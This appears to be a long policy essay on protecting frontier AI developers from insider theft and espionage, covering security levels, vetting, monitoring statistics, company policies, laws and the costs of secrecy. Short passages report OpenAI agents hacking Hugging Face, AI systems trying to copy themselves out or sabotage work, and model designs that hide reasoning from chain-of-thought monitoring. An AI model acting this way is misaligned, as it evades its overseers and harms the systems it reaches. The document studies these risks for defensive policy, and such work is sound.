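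Security could also affect the number of competitors. Tighter security may attract new teams because it better protects the winner, while weak security lets a team enter the race with stolen weights. Armstrong and colleagues find that when all the teams know each other's capability, adding teams always increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. It is unclear whether tighter security would raise or lower the number of serious competitors, since few organizations can afford frontier training anyway.

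Jordan's argument concerns the race to build AGI, and he sets misuse aside. He accepts that the case for better security is much stronger if the main worry is criminals or terrorists using a stolen model. Even then, he sees a possible benefit in weak security, because companies might not create a dangerous capability if they knew others would steal and misuse it. This seems optimistic, since companies would have to give up a profitable model because of harm that falls mostly on other people.

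### Spying that reassures a rival

A worried state can also learn from spying that its rival is not about to gain a decisive advantage. Without such information, each side may prepare for the worst and move faster than it needs to.

One proposal for preventing an AI race from ending in war depends on this kind of spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that any state trying to dominate others with superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,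 and argues that it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

The threat deters a state only if that state expects others to discover its project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore include espionage and more openness about data centres in their strategy. They also recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from large populations. The race model leaves out sabotage, which changes the options of a laggard that learns it is far behind. In the race model the laggard can only cut corners or accept defeat, but under MAIM it can also threaten to stop the leader.

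The same strategy calls for strong protection of model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. A company at RAND's level 3 could keep out most terrorists while still letting a capable state see its progress. But a company that reached level 5 might hide its progress even from the states whose fears MAIM is supposed to calm. They could then assume the worst, unless the company or its government showed them what it was doing in some other way.

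Critics can reply that spies can't observe AI projects reliably enough for this. A column in The New Indian Express makes the point against a different proposal, Amodei's idea of modelling a speed limit for self-improving AI on the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. It argues that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The column adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

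The difficulty is worse for MAIM, because a mistake could lead to an attack. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20. Spies detect 80 per cent of such bids, but also report a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 30 per cent of their reports would then be correct. A government that acted on every report would usually sabotage a project that posed no such threat, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late to stop a real bid.

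An employee or intruder inside the company could observe things that satellites can't, so MAIM gives states another reason to recruit insiders at frontier developers. An insider who can report on a secret training run may also be able to steal the method or damage the run. The company can't know whether a spy intends to report, steal or sabotage, and a government that learns of the spy will probably not feel reassured.

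Spying may also embolden the state that does it, as it may have emboldened Stalin over Korea. A government that learned it was about to take the lead in AI might become more aggressive.

Rivals could get some of the same reassurance from evidence that a company provides voluntarily. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could confirm what a company's best systems can do without revealing how it built them. This would help make disclosure both honest and credible, at least among governments that trust the evaluators. Beijing might have little reason to trust a team that an American company had invited in. The company would also be giving several more people the access that a foreign intelligence service wants.

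## Which measures address people, and who has adopted them

Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would pose the same risks, so a company that admits them has one more reason to limit what any single person can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for doing this at each of their insight security levels. They describe what each level would probably require but leave companies to decide how much to protect their secrets.

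### From exit procedures to onsite living quarters

At ISL2, managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them. There is no formal system of compartments, but anyone who wants to share more widely has to give a reason. When an employee leaves, the company promptly cancels her logins and door access and collects her laptop and drives. It also has her confirm that she has returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts, and reminds her what she has agreed to keep secret. ISL2 also includes security training and whistleblower protection.

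These steps stop former employees from using forgotten logins, and they reduce what an outsider can reach through one hijacked account. They don't stop someone from copying files before resigning, which is what xAI says its engineer did. A company also can't take back what a departing researcher remembers, though the reminder may help if the researcher hadn't realized that some of it was secret.

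ISL3 is the first level meant to stop a deliberate insider. The company runs background checks on new hires for sensitive roles and formalizes need-to-know sharing by dividing information into compartments. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of people allowed access, and its own nondisclosure agreement. The login system enforces the list, and monitoring software raises an alert if someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place.

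Other software learns how each employee normally behaves and flags changes, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Staff are not allowed to use personal devices for AI research or, with few exceptions, to plug in removable drives. Security staff randomly check desks and equipment.

Screening can expose a false identity or a criminal record, but not a plan that someone forms later. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years before he started copying its files. Prosecutors said he pasted text from the files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. ISL4 would make this harder, because the operating system would mark every copy made from a sensitive file and stop it from going to an unapproved destination.

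ISL4 is meant to withstand most foreign intelligence services, and its rules extend to employees' private lives. Employees need approval for foreign travel, especially to high-risk countries. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must report any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. They may work remotely only from a few approved locations, and the company reviews papers and posts that touch on sensitive research.

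The reporting rule is useful even though a recruited spy will presumably leave her recruiter off the form. If the company discovers the relationship, it can ask why she hid it without first having to prove espionage. The rule also gives honest employees an occasion to mention a new friend who asks a lot of questions about work.

At ISL4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague who approves every request. The riskiest areas have biometric locks. Prosecutors allege that an intern scanned Ding's badge for him, which would not work with a fingerprint reader. People in powerful positions must take holidays and rotate duties, so somebody else does their job for a while and may notice anything they were hiding. Guards can search bags at the exit, and scanners check for unregistered wireless devices. Such a scan might have found the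 recorder at OpenAI if it was transmitting.

A patient planted operative with a clean record could pass all these checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who say such people remain difficult to detect, rely mainly on dividing research into compartments, which have separate encryption keys at ISL4. This limits an operative to one area of research, though she would still get everything in it.

At ISL5, only people with a government security clearance or an equivalent may see certain insights. Clearance must come from a single country, and the company does not routinely share those insights with foreign nationals. Staff may discuss the work only in approved secure areas and may not do it remotely. Nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and moving between them requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. The company might also require staff to live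 on or next to the site, which would limit their unsupervised contact with outsiders.

Security clearances would not stop every spy. Ana Montes held one for most of the time she spied for Cuba. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared staff a more direct defence against planted operatives than compartmentalisation, but still an imperfect one.

### Clearances that a company can issue itself

The most detailed attempt to turn level 5 into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, published in March 2026. It is meant to let frontier developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but states that being listed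 does not imply endorsement.

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to protected models and critical systems. The levels rank jobs within a company, so a company at security level 5 would employ people at all five sensitivity levels.

| Job level | Checks before access | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background form | Secrecy and monitoring |
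| SenL-3 | Detailed background form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also notice of travel and two-person approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also special custody rules and restrictions after leaving |

The form is modeled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but the company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when monitoring turns up something worrying. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks to closely observing what the custodians do on sensitive systems.

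Only custodians may enter the hardened rooms unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Every terminal on the protected network must be in such a room. Read literally, these rules mean that a researcher using one needs either the highest clearance or an escort who has it.

Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve important operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues think this rule is particularly important because private vetting will miss some capable spies. They repeat advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to rotate the duty so that it is harder for two people to conspire.

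Suppose two of 20 custodians are working together. If one of them can choose who approves her access request, she will choose her accomplice. If software picks the approver at random from the other 19, she gets him about 5 per cent of the time. But she can try again, and after 13 requests she has a better than even chance of having drawn him at least once. Random selection therefore works much better if someone also asks why she keeps requesting access.

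The draft is in some ways less strict than ISL5. It lets staff work in offices away from the data centre, for example in San Francisco, if the company builds them to the same standard. It relies on the company's own clearance and doesn't settle how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. Each company would certify its own buildings. The draft leaves open whether that provides meaningful assurance, and how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

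Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance, but doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. A company can't check, for example, whether the people it calls for references appear in intelligence files.

Gekker and colleagues propose that the government help vet AI developers' staff. It could extend security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts. A clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. It may involve a polygraph, and lying to the investigators can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. The government could instead run only selected checks, such as looking for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. This would reveal less about employees' private lives and would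 probably be quicker to introduce.

The industry leaders, officials and other experts behind the agenda, more than 20 in all, ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include them among their ten most important priorities. This suggests that they see vetting as a fairly cheap improvement rather than the main defence.

### A hundred false alarms

After an employee passes screening, a company relies partly on monitoring software to detect any theft. Because thieves are rare, even very accurate software will mostly flag honest people.

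Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are malicious, and an alarm that flags 90 per cent of malicious insiders and 2 per cent of everyone else. The alarm would flag four or five malicious insiders and about 100 honest employees, so only about one flagged person in 23 would be malicious.

The alarm still raises the chance that a particular employee is malicious from 0.1 per cent to about 4 per cent. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but it justifies a discreet check of records the company already holds, for example to see whether the downloads match the person's current project. Investigators need to interview the employee or suspend their access only if something important remains unexplained. They should also keep the list of flagged people confidential, since nearly everyone on it is innocent.

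A second check can clear most of the innocent people whom the alarm flagged. If it clears 95 per cent of them and correctly identifies 80 per cent of the malicious people flagged, about five innocent and four malicious people remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag someone for working at strange hours before a deadline, the second will often repeat the first one's error. The two checks together also miss more than one of the five insiders on average.

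Cost may limit how thoroughly a company can investigate. If its monitoring alarm produced 100 false positives a month and each took ten hours to resolve, the company would need about seven full-time investigators to handle them. Rushed investigators will start to dismiss alarms, including real ones, out of habit.

Compartments make the alarm more useful. Suppose only 200 people can open the most sensitive research, and two of the five insiders are among them. If the same alarm covered only those 200, it would produce about two true alarms and four false ones. It would miss the other three insiders, but they would have no access to that research.

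The true detection rate is probably below 90 per cent. The software compares people's behaviour with their own past behaviour, so someone who has taken a little information every week since her first month may look normal. It also cannot detect someone who reads only what her job requires and passes it on in conversation.

Colleagues may notice things that software doesn't. The NIST text in the SL5 draft says there is "compelling evidence" that some kinds of insider crime often follow patterns of disgruntled behaviour or conflict at work. It therefore recommends using personnel records to focus monitoring, with lawyers involved to protect privacy. But many honest employees also have conflicts at work. Suppose one in 1,000 employees were malicious, and half of them and a tenth of everyone else had such a conflict in a given year. Only about one in 200 of the people in conflict would be malicious.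 Workplace conflict is more useful for deciding which existing alarm to examine first, or who might need help.

Polygraphs have the same problem. A 2003 report by the US National Research Council used the hypothetical example of testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while one lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the spies. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994.

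A canary trap avoids some of this trouble because the investigation starts with a leaked document. The company gives each person or team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, for example with one setting changed in a training recipe. If a version turns up outside, the company knows whose copy it was. The trap fails if the thief paraphrases the document or if a rival obtains it and keeps it secret. The person whose copy leaked may also be innocent, because someone else could have taken it.

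### Whether insider programmes reduce losses

The best evidence that monitoring reduces theft comes from restaurants, whose secrets are less valuable than those of AI developers. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that introduced software for detecting theft by staff. The restaurants got the software at different times, so those that already had it could be compared with those that didn't yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior rather than because the companies replaced them.

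This is good evidence that employees steal less when they know somebody is watching. But a waiter who pockets cash does it repeatedly and leaves traces in the till, so software can learn the pattern and researchers can count the losses. A spy may need to succeed only once, and may expect monitoring and plan for it. The deterrent effect probably applies best to an engineer who is tempted to take files to a new job.

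Surveys of large companies provide weaker evidence. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey on insider incidents was sponsored by DTEX, a monitoring company that sells products for finding such incidents faster. It found that companies taking less than 31 days to contain an incident had average annual costs of $10.6 million, compared with $18.7 million for those taking more than 91 days. Quick containment may save money, but small incidents are also easier to contain.

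Better evidence would be hard to get for espionage. A company that starts monitoring will discover thefts it would previously have missed, so its recorded losses may rise even as its real losses fall. If it records no thefts, it can't easily tell whether it deterred the spies or failed to notice them. The case for most measures in RAND's higher levels therefore rests on expert judgement and reasoning about how they would block a known method of attack. That reasoning is strongest for controls such as two-person access, which a company can test by having trusted staff try to get round them.

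### What the companies have promised

Frontier developers publish policies on how they will secure dangerous models. These policies mostly concern model weights and tend to be more specific about outside attackers than about staff.

Anthropic has specified most clearly which insiders its safeguards cover, partly by narrowing an earlier promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request more access. The exclusion also applied to insiders compromised by a state.

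Under its amended ASL-3 standard, Anthropic no longer claimed that its defences would stop the insiders best placed to steal model weights. It kept some protection against them, since it said that two people had to authorize access to weights. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so meeting the amended ASL-3 standard does not by itself mean that a company has reached level 3.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on a public roadmap and regular risk reports. One goal on the roadmap is to keep central records of the company's most important AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. This could reveal misuse that no single manager would notice. Anthropic will report its progress on the roadmap's goals, but missing this one would not oblige it to stop developing models.

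OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started using fingerprint scans at some doors and restricting projects to small groups. Staff working on one model had to check that a colleague was in the group before discussing it. These measures resemble some from ISL3 and ISL4. The recorder case suggests they did not cover every important room, since prosecutors say an engineer repeatedly entered a conference room he had no right to use.

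The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly RAND's security level 2 for models that could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Because level 3 is the first to cover insiders, a company following this advice might not defend against its own staff until its models could already greatly speed up AI research.

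xAI said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor". A disgruntled engineer is a non-state actor, but the phrase doesn't make clear whether xAI had her in mind. Meta's framework of February 2025 said that it would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it against theft. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* says the company is still refining its practices for managing such risks.

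| Company | Published position on insiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in 2025; in 2026 set a goal of searching development records for worrying behaviour |
| OpenAI | Says safeguards must withstand internal as well as external attackers |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends RAND's levels, which cover insiders from level 3 |
| Meta | In 2025, promised to restrict high-risk models to a core team |
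| xAI | In 2025, claimed protection against non-state actors |

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company does what it says. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people have access at each level, how they vet those people, how often staff break security rules, and what protects staff from social engineering. They suggest giving these details to regulators in confidence, because a public list of defences would also help a thief. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

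They want the reports to cover misuse as well as theft. Staff can sometimes use versions of a model without the safety filters that public users get. An employee could use such a version for a cyberattack, or ask it for help evading the company's own controls, without stealing the weights.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties" and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company must also report on those internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has largely the same text.

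Both laws require a company to follow its own plan but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, set no minimum standard for it. Neither law requires staff screening, access limits or two-person approval. A company could comply with a plan that promises very little, though publishing the plan at least lets customers, employees and journalists see how little it promises.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents. Delaney and colleagues explain that companies normally have 15 days to do so, but only one day if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. The law counts weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a spy copying its weights might have no duty under this rule to tell anyone, even if the spy's employer went on to use the model for years.

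Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect their models against insider threats, including an AI system that tries to copy itself outside the company or sabotage the company's work. The measures the code names include training in how to recognize and report insider threats, and background checks on people who could reach unencrypted weights. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents to it within 2 to 15 days, including breaches in which someone takes the weights.

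Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but has to show that it does by other means. Delaney and colleagues are less sure that the Act itself covers models that a company uses only internally.

These rules all protect weights more directly than algorithmic insights. Trade-secret law covers those insights, but it applies mainly after someone has taken them.

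### Help from the US government

A developer that does classified work for the US government must accept government vetting for part of its staff. Organizations that handle classified information must also run an insider threat programme led by a senior official. These requirements apply only to classified work, though, and a company's most valuable commercial research may never be classified. A researcher could therefore know how to train the company's best model without holding a clearance.

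In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told government departments to work with leading developers on protecting their innovations from risks including insider threats. Congress went a little further in the defence authorization act of December 2025, which directed the Defense Department to write a security framework for companies that supply it with AI. Gekker and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this provision as a model for covering insider, workforce and supply-chain risks. The provision applies to companies through their defence contracts and does not create an industry-wide vetting system.

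In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues described most of what the companies would need as still to be done. They want the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to give developers unclassified warnings about how foreign states target their staff. They also want the government to help companies get the facility clearances that classified work requires. Background checks outside classified work would need a clear legal basis, including rules on which companies and jobs they cover.

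In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would develop personnel security alongside secure hardware, software and buildings. The programme is meant to give the government and industry the option of stopping even the most capable states if they later decide they need to. Preparing early makes sense for vetting, because training investigators and agreeing on legal powers takes time, and the decision to use them may come suddenly.

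### How secure the companies are now

Outsiders can only estimate how well the companies would withstand attacks by their own staff or a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say most frontier developers might already have the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading company at RAND's level 2 in early 2026, working towards level 3. Both are informed guesses, and neither assesses a specific real company.

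Each level includes all the ones below it, so a few impressive measures don't place a company at a higher level. A developer with fingerprint locks and secret project groups is still below ISL4 if a former contractor's login still works or a researcher can take files home on a drive. Journalists are more likely to hear about the impressive measures than about gaps like these.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach level 3 within about a year and level 4 within two to three years, using their own money. They think level 5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. The first estimate implies that at least some leading companies had not reached level 3 by mid-2026, and so could not claim to stop a determined insider.

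The SL5 Task Force has a more ambitious timeline. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said it wanted American companies to have the option of level 5 within three years. The 2026 draft gives the date as 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force acknowledges that current best practice does not reach level 5, and says companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it unless something changes.

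OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Counting five years from the estimate by Gekker and colleagues, it would be able to protect them from the strongest states in mid-2031. If both dates are right, there will be a gap of about three years in which OpenAI's staff could give away both a system that does research and the methods behind it.

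## What secrecy and vetting cost

Almost none of the people a company vets, monitors or restricts to certain information would ever have stolen anything. Strict rules may drive some of them away or keep them from building on each other's work, and a leak investigation may scare someone out of reporting a danger. No frontier developer has published measurements of these effects, so the evidence comes mostly from universities, wartime inventors and a few disputed dismissals.

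### How many researchers come from abroad

Frontier developers don't publish the nationalities of their research staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in the October article republished by Mint that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, but it gave no percentages.

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, made the best-known estimate for the wider field. It studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree to indicate where they came from. Of the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken that degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures include universities and are four years old. They also count someone who moved to America as a child as American.

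Meta named 11 new researchers when it set up its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025. The New York Times later reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Star recruits may differ from the rest of the staff, but these hires fit the estimate Gladstone AI heard, that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad.

Many foreign-born researchers have since become American citizens, so a rule against foreign nationals would exclude fewer people than these figures suggest. Under ISL5, the rule could still bar a large part of a research team from the most sensitive work.

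### The rocket scientist America sent away

People who worry about losing foreign talent often cite Qian Xuesen. He came from China to study in the United States in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a security clearance and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because the FBI suspected he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his luggage and jailed him for about two weeks.

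The government then ordered his deportation but wouldn't let him go, because he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance, until the two countries reached an understanding that also covered American prisoners held in China. He sailed in September 1955 and was soon leading China's missile programme. In 1966 China tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had wanted to keep him in America, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

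The case doesn't show how much time Qian saved China. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, plans and advisers until 1960, so he wasn't China's only source of expertise. He might have returned to China by choice, although he had applied for American citizenship in 1949. But nobody has publicly proved that he spied for China while he worked in America, and by forcing him out the American government gave China his tacit knowledge.

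In *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Guive Assadi warns that measures against spying may backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious AI projects. Researchers who leave can take their skills to a less careful company.

### Scientists after the China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related crimes, from November 2018 to February 2022. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to China rather than stolen secrets. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in 2021. Nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The rest included defendants whose cases were still open and some who were abroad. When the department ended the initiative, it said the programme had created a harmful perception of bias but that it had found no bias in the prosecutions.

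*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in the winter of 2021 to 2022. About 72 per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

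Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group of other scientists. Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave, so Xie and colleagues tracked migration by finding scientists whose papers switched from listing an American institution to listing a foreign one. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it rose faster after 2018. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent.

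These counts don't isolate the effect of the initiative. By 2021, there were more Chinese scientists in America overall, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic had changed many people's plans.

In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 American scientists after the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries, especially when Jia's team accounted for the impact of publications. This comparison is better evidence of harm than a rising count of departures, though the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

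A Carnegie Endowment study is more reassuring about AI. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. High pay and good access to chips may outweigh fear, at least for people who already have a job. The study can't show how many younger researchers decided not to come.

### Vetting everyone by the same rules

A company can reduce the risk from insiders without using nationality as evidence. In a 2019 study for the National Science Foundation, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined foreign influence on research. It recommended treating undisclosed foreign ties as a matter of research integrity, with clear disclosure rules for everyone, and stressed how much American science depends on foreign talent.

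Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them Chinese nationals. Five of the researchers are spies, and four of those spies are Chinese nationals. If the company dismisses all its Chinese nationals, it removes four spies and loses 396 innocent researchers. The remaining spy can still read everything if the company doesn't compartmentalize its research. If the company keeps everyone but divides its research equally into ten compartments, with each person in only one, the five spies can reach at most half of it.

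The comparison slightly overstates how well compartments work, because employees also learn about each other's work in casual conversation. Using both measures would protect more secrets than using either alone, if the company could still do good research with its remaining staff. But a foreign service that could no longer place its own nationals would probably recruit others, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, an American.

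Rules that apply to everyone can still burden some employees more than others. The travel approvals and reports of foreign relationships that start at ISL4 are a small nuisance for an employee whose family lives in Ohio, but they can affect every holiday and many phone calls for one whose parents live in Shanghai. A company can limit the harm by explaining what it will do with the reports, approving ordinary family visits quickly and helping employees threatened by a foreign government.

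### What wartime patent secrecy cost

Compartments and publication limits also keep results from honest people who could improve on them. The economist Daniel Gross measured this kind of loss in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), a study of the US Patent Office during the Second World War. The office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, most heavily in fields important to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended.

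Because the programme started and ended suddenly, Gross could compare the affected inventions and fields with others, before and after the war. Companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and reduced how much other inventors built on them.

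But the orders apparently achieved the government's aim of keeping sensitive technology out of public view. Gross's study therefore doesn't support claims that secrecy never works or that it does little harm. It also can't measure the value of what Germany or Japan failed to learn.

An AI company can use a secret method in every product it makes, whereas a wartime inventor with a secret patent often couldn't sell the invention to ordinary customers. AI companies therefore probably lose less from secrecy than the inventors Gross studied, and most of the loss probably falls on outsiders who might have improved the method. A company loses more if its compartments are so strict that its own researchers can't see each other's results.

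The officials who chose which inventions to keep secret may also have picked the fields with the most to lose from secrecy. Gross compares similar inventions to reduce this problem, but wartime demand for radar and synthetic rubber rose and fell for many reasons besides secrecy.

### Companies that publish less

Frontier developers were already limiting what their staff could publish before 2025. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he complained of increasing limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish.

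In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and was requiring researchers to get more approvals than before. Some researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

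In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish economic research with unwelcome findings, such as harm to jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. OpenAI denied suppressing such work.

These reports rely mainly on staff who were unhappy with the decisions, and nobody has published a count of blocked papers. The reports also describe several motives for withholding research. A company may protect its lead by holding back a training method for six months, but it protects only its reputation when it withholds a finding about jobs. An office that reviews both kinds of research can easily describe an embarrassing result as a sensitive one.

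### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whose work involved the design of its newest models, one of its most closely guarded secrets. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper urging companies to preserve it. Their colleague Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the paper, was a programme manager on the safety team.

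Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. In the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it.

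After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July, OpenAI let the testing organization METR investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. The Free Press Journal reports that the outside team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Korbak thought the team had too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

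On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later the company called them all to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

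OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October note from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They added that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave mistakes made in good faith, and that it generally kept employment matters private.

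OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers responded on 8 October by publishing a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and said they had spoken to outsiders within their mandate, in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they acted "within the working norms of the time". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors,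 preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organizations.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the reason the company gave him for his dismissal was that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

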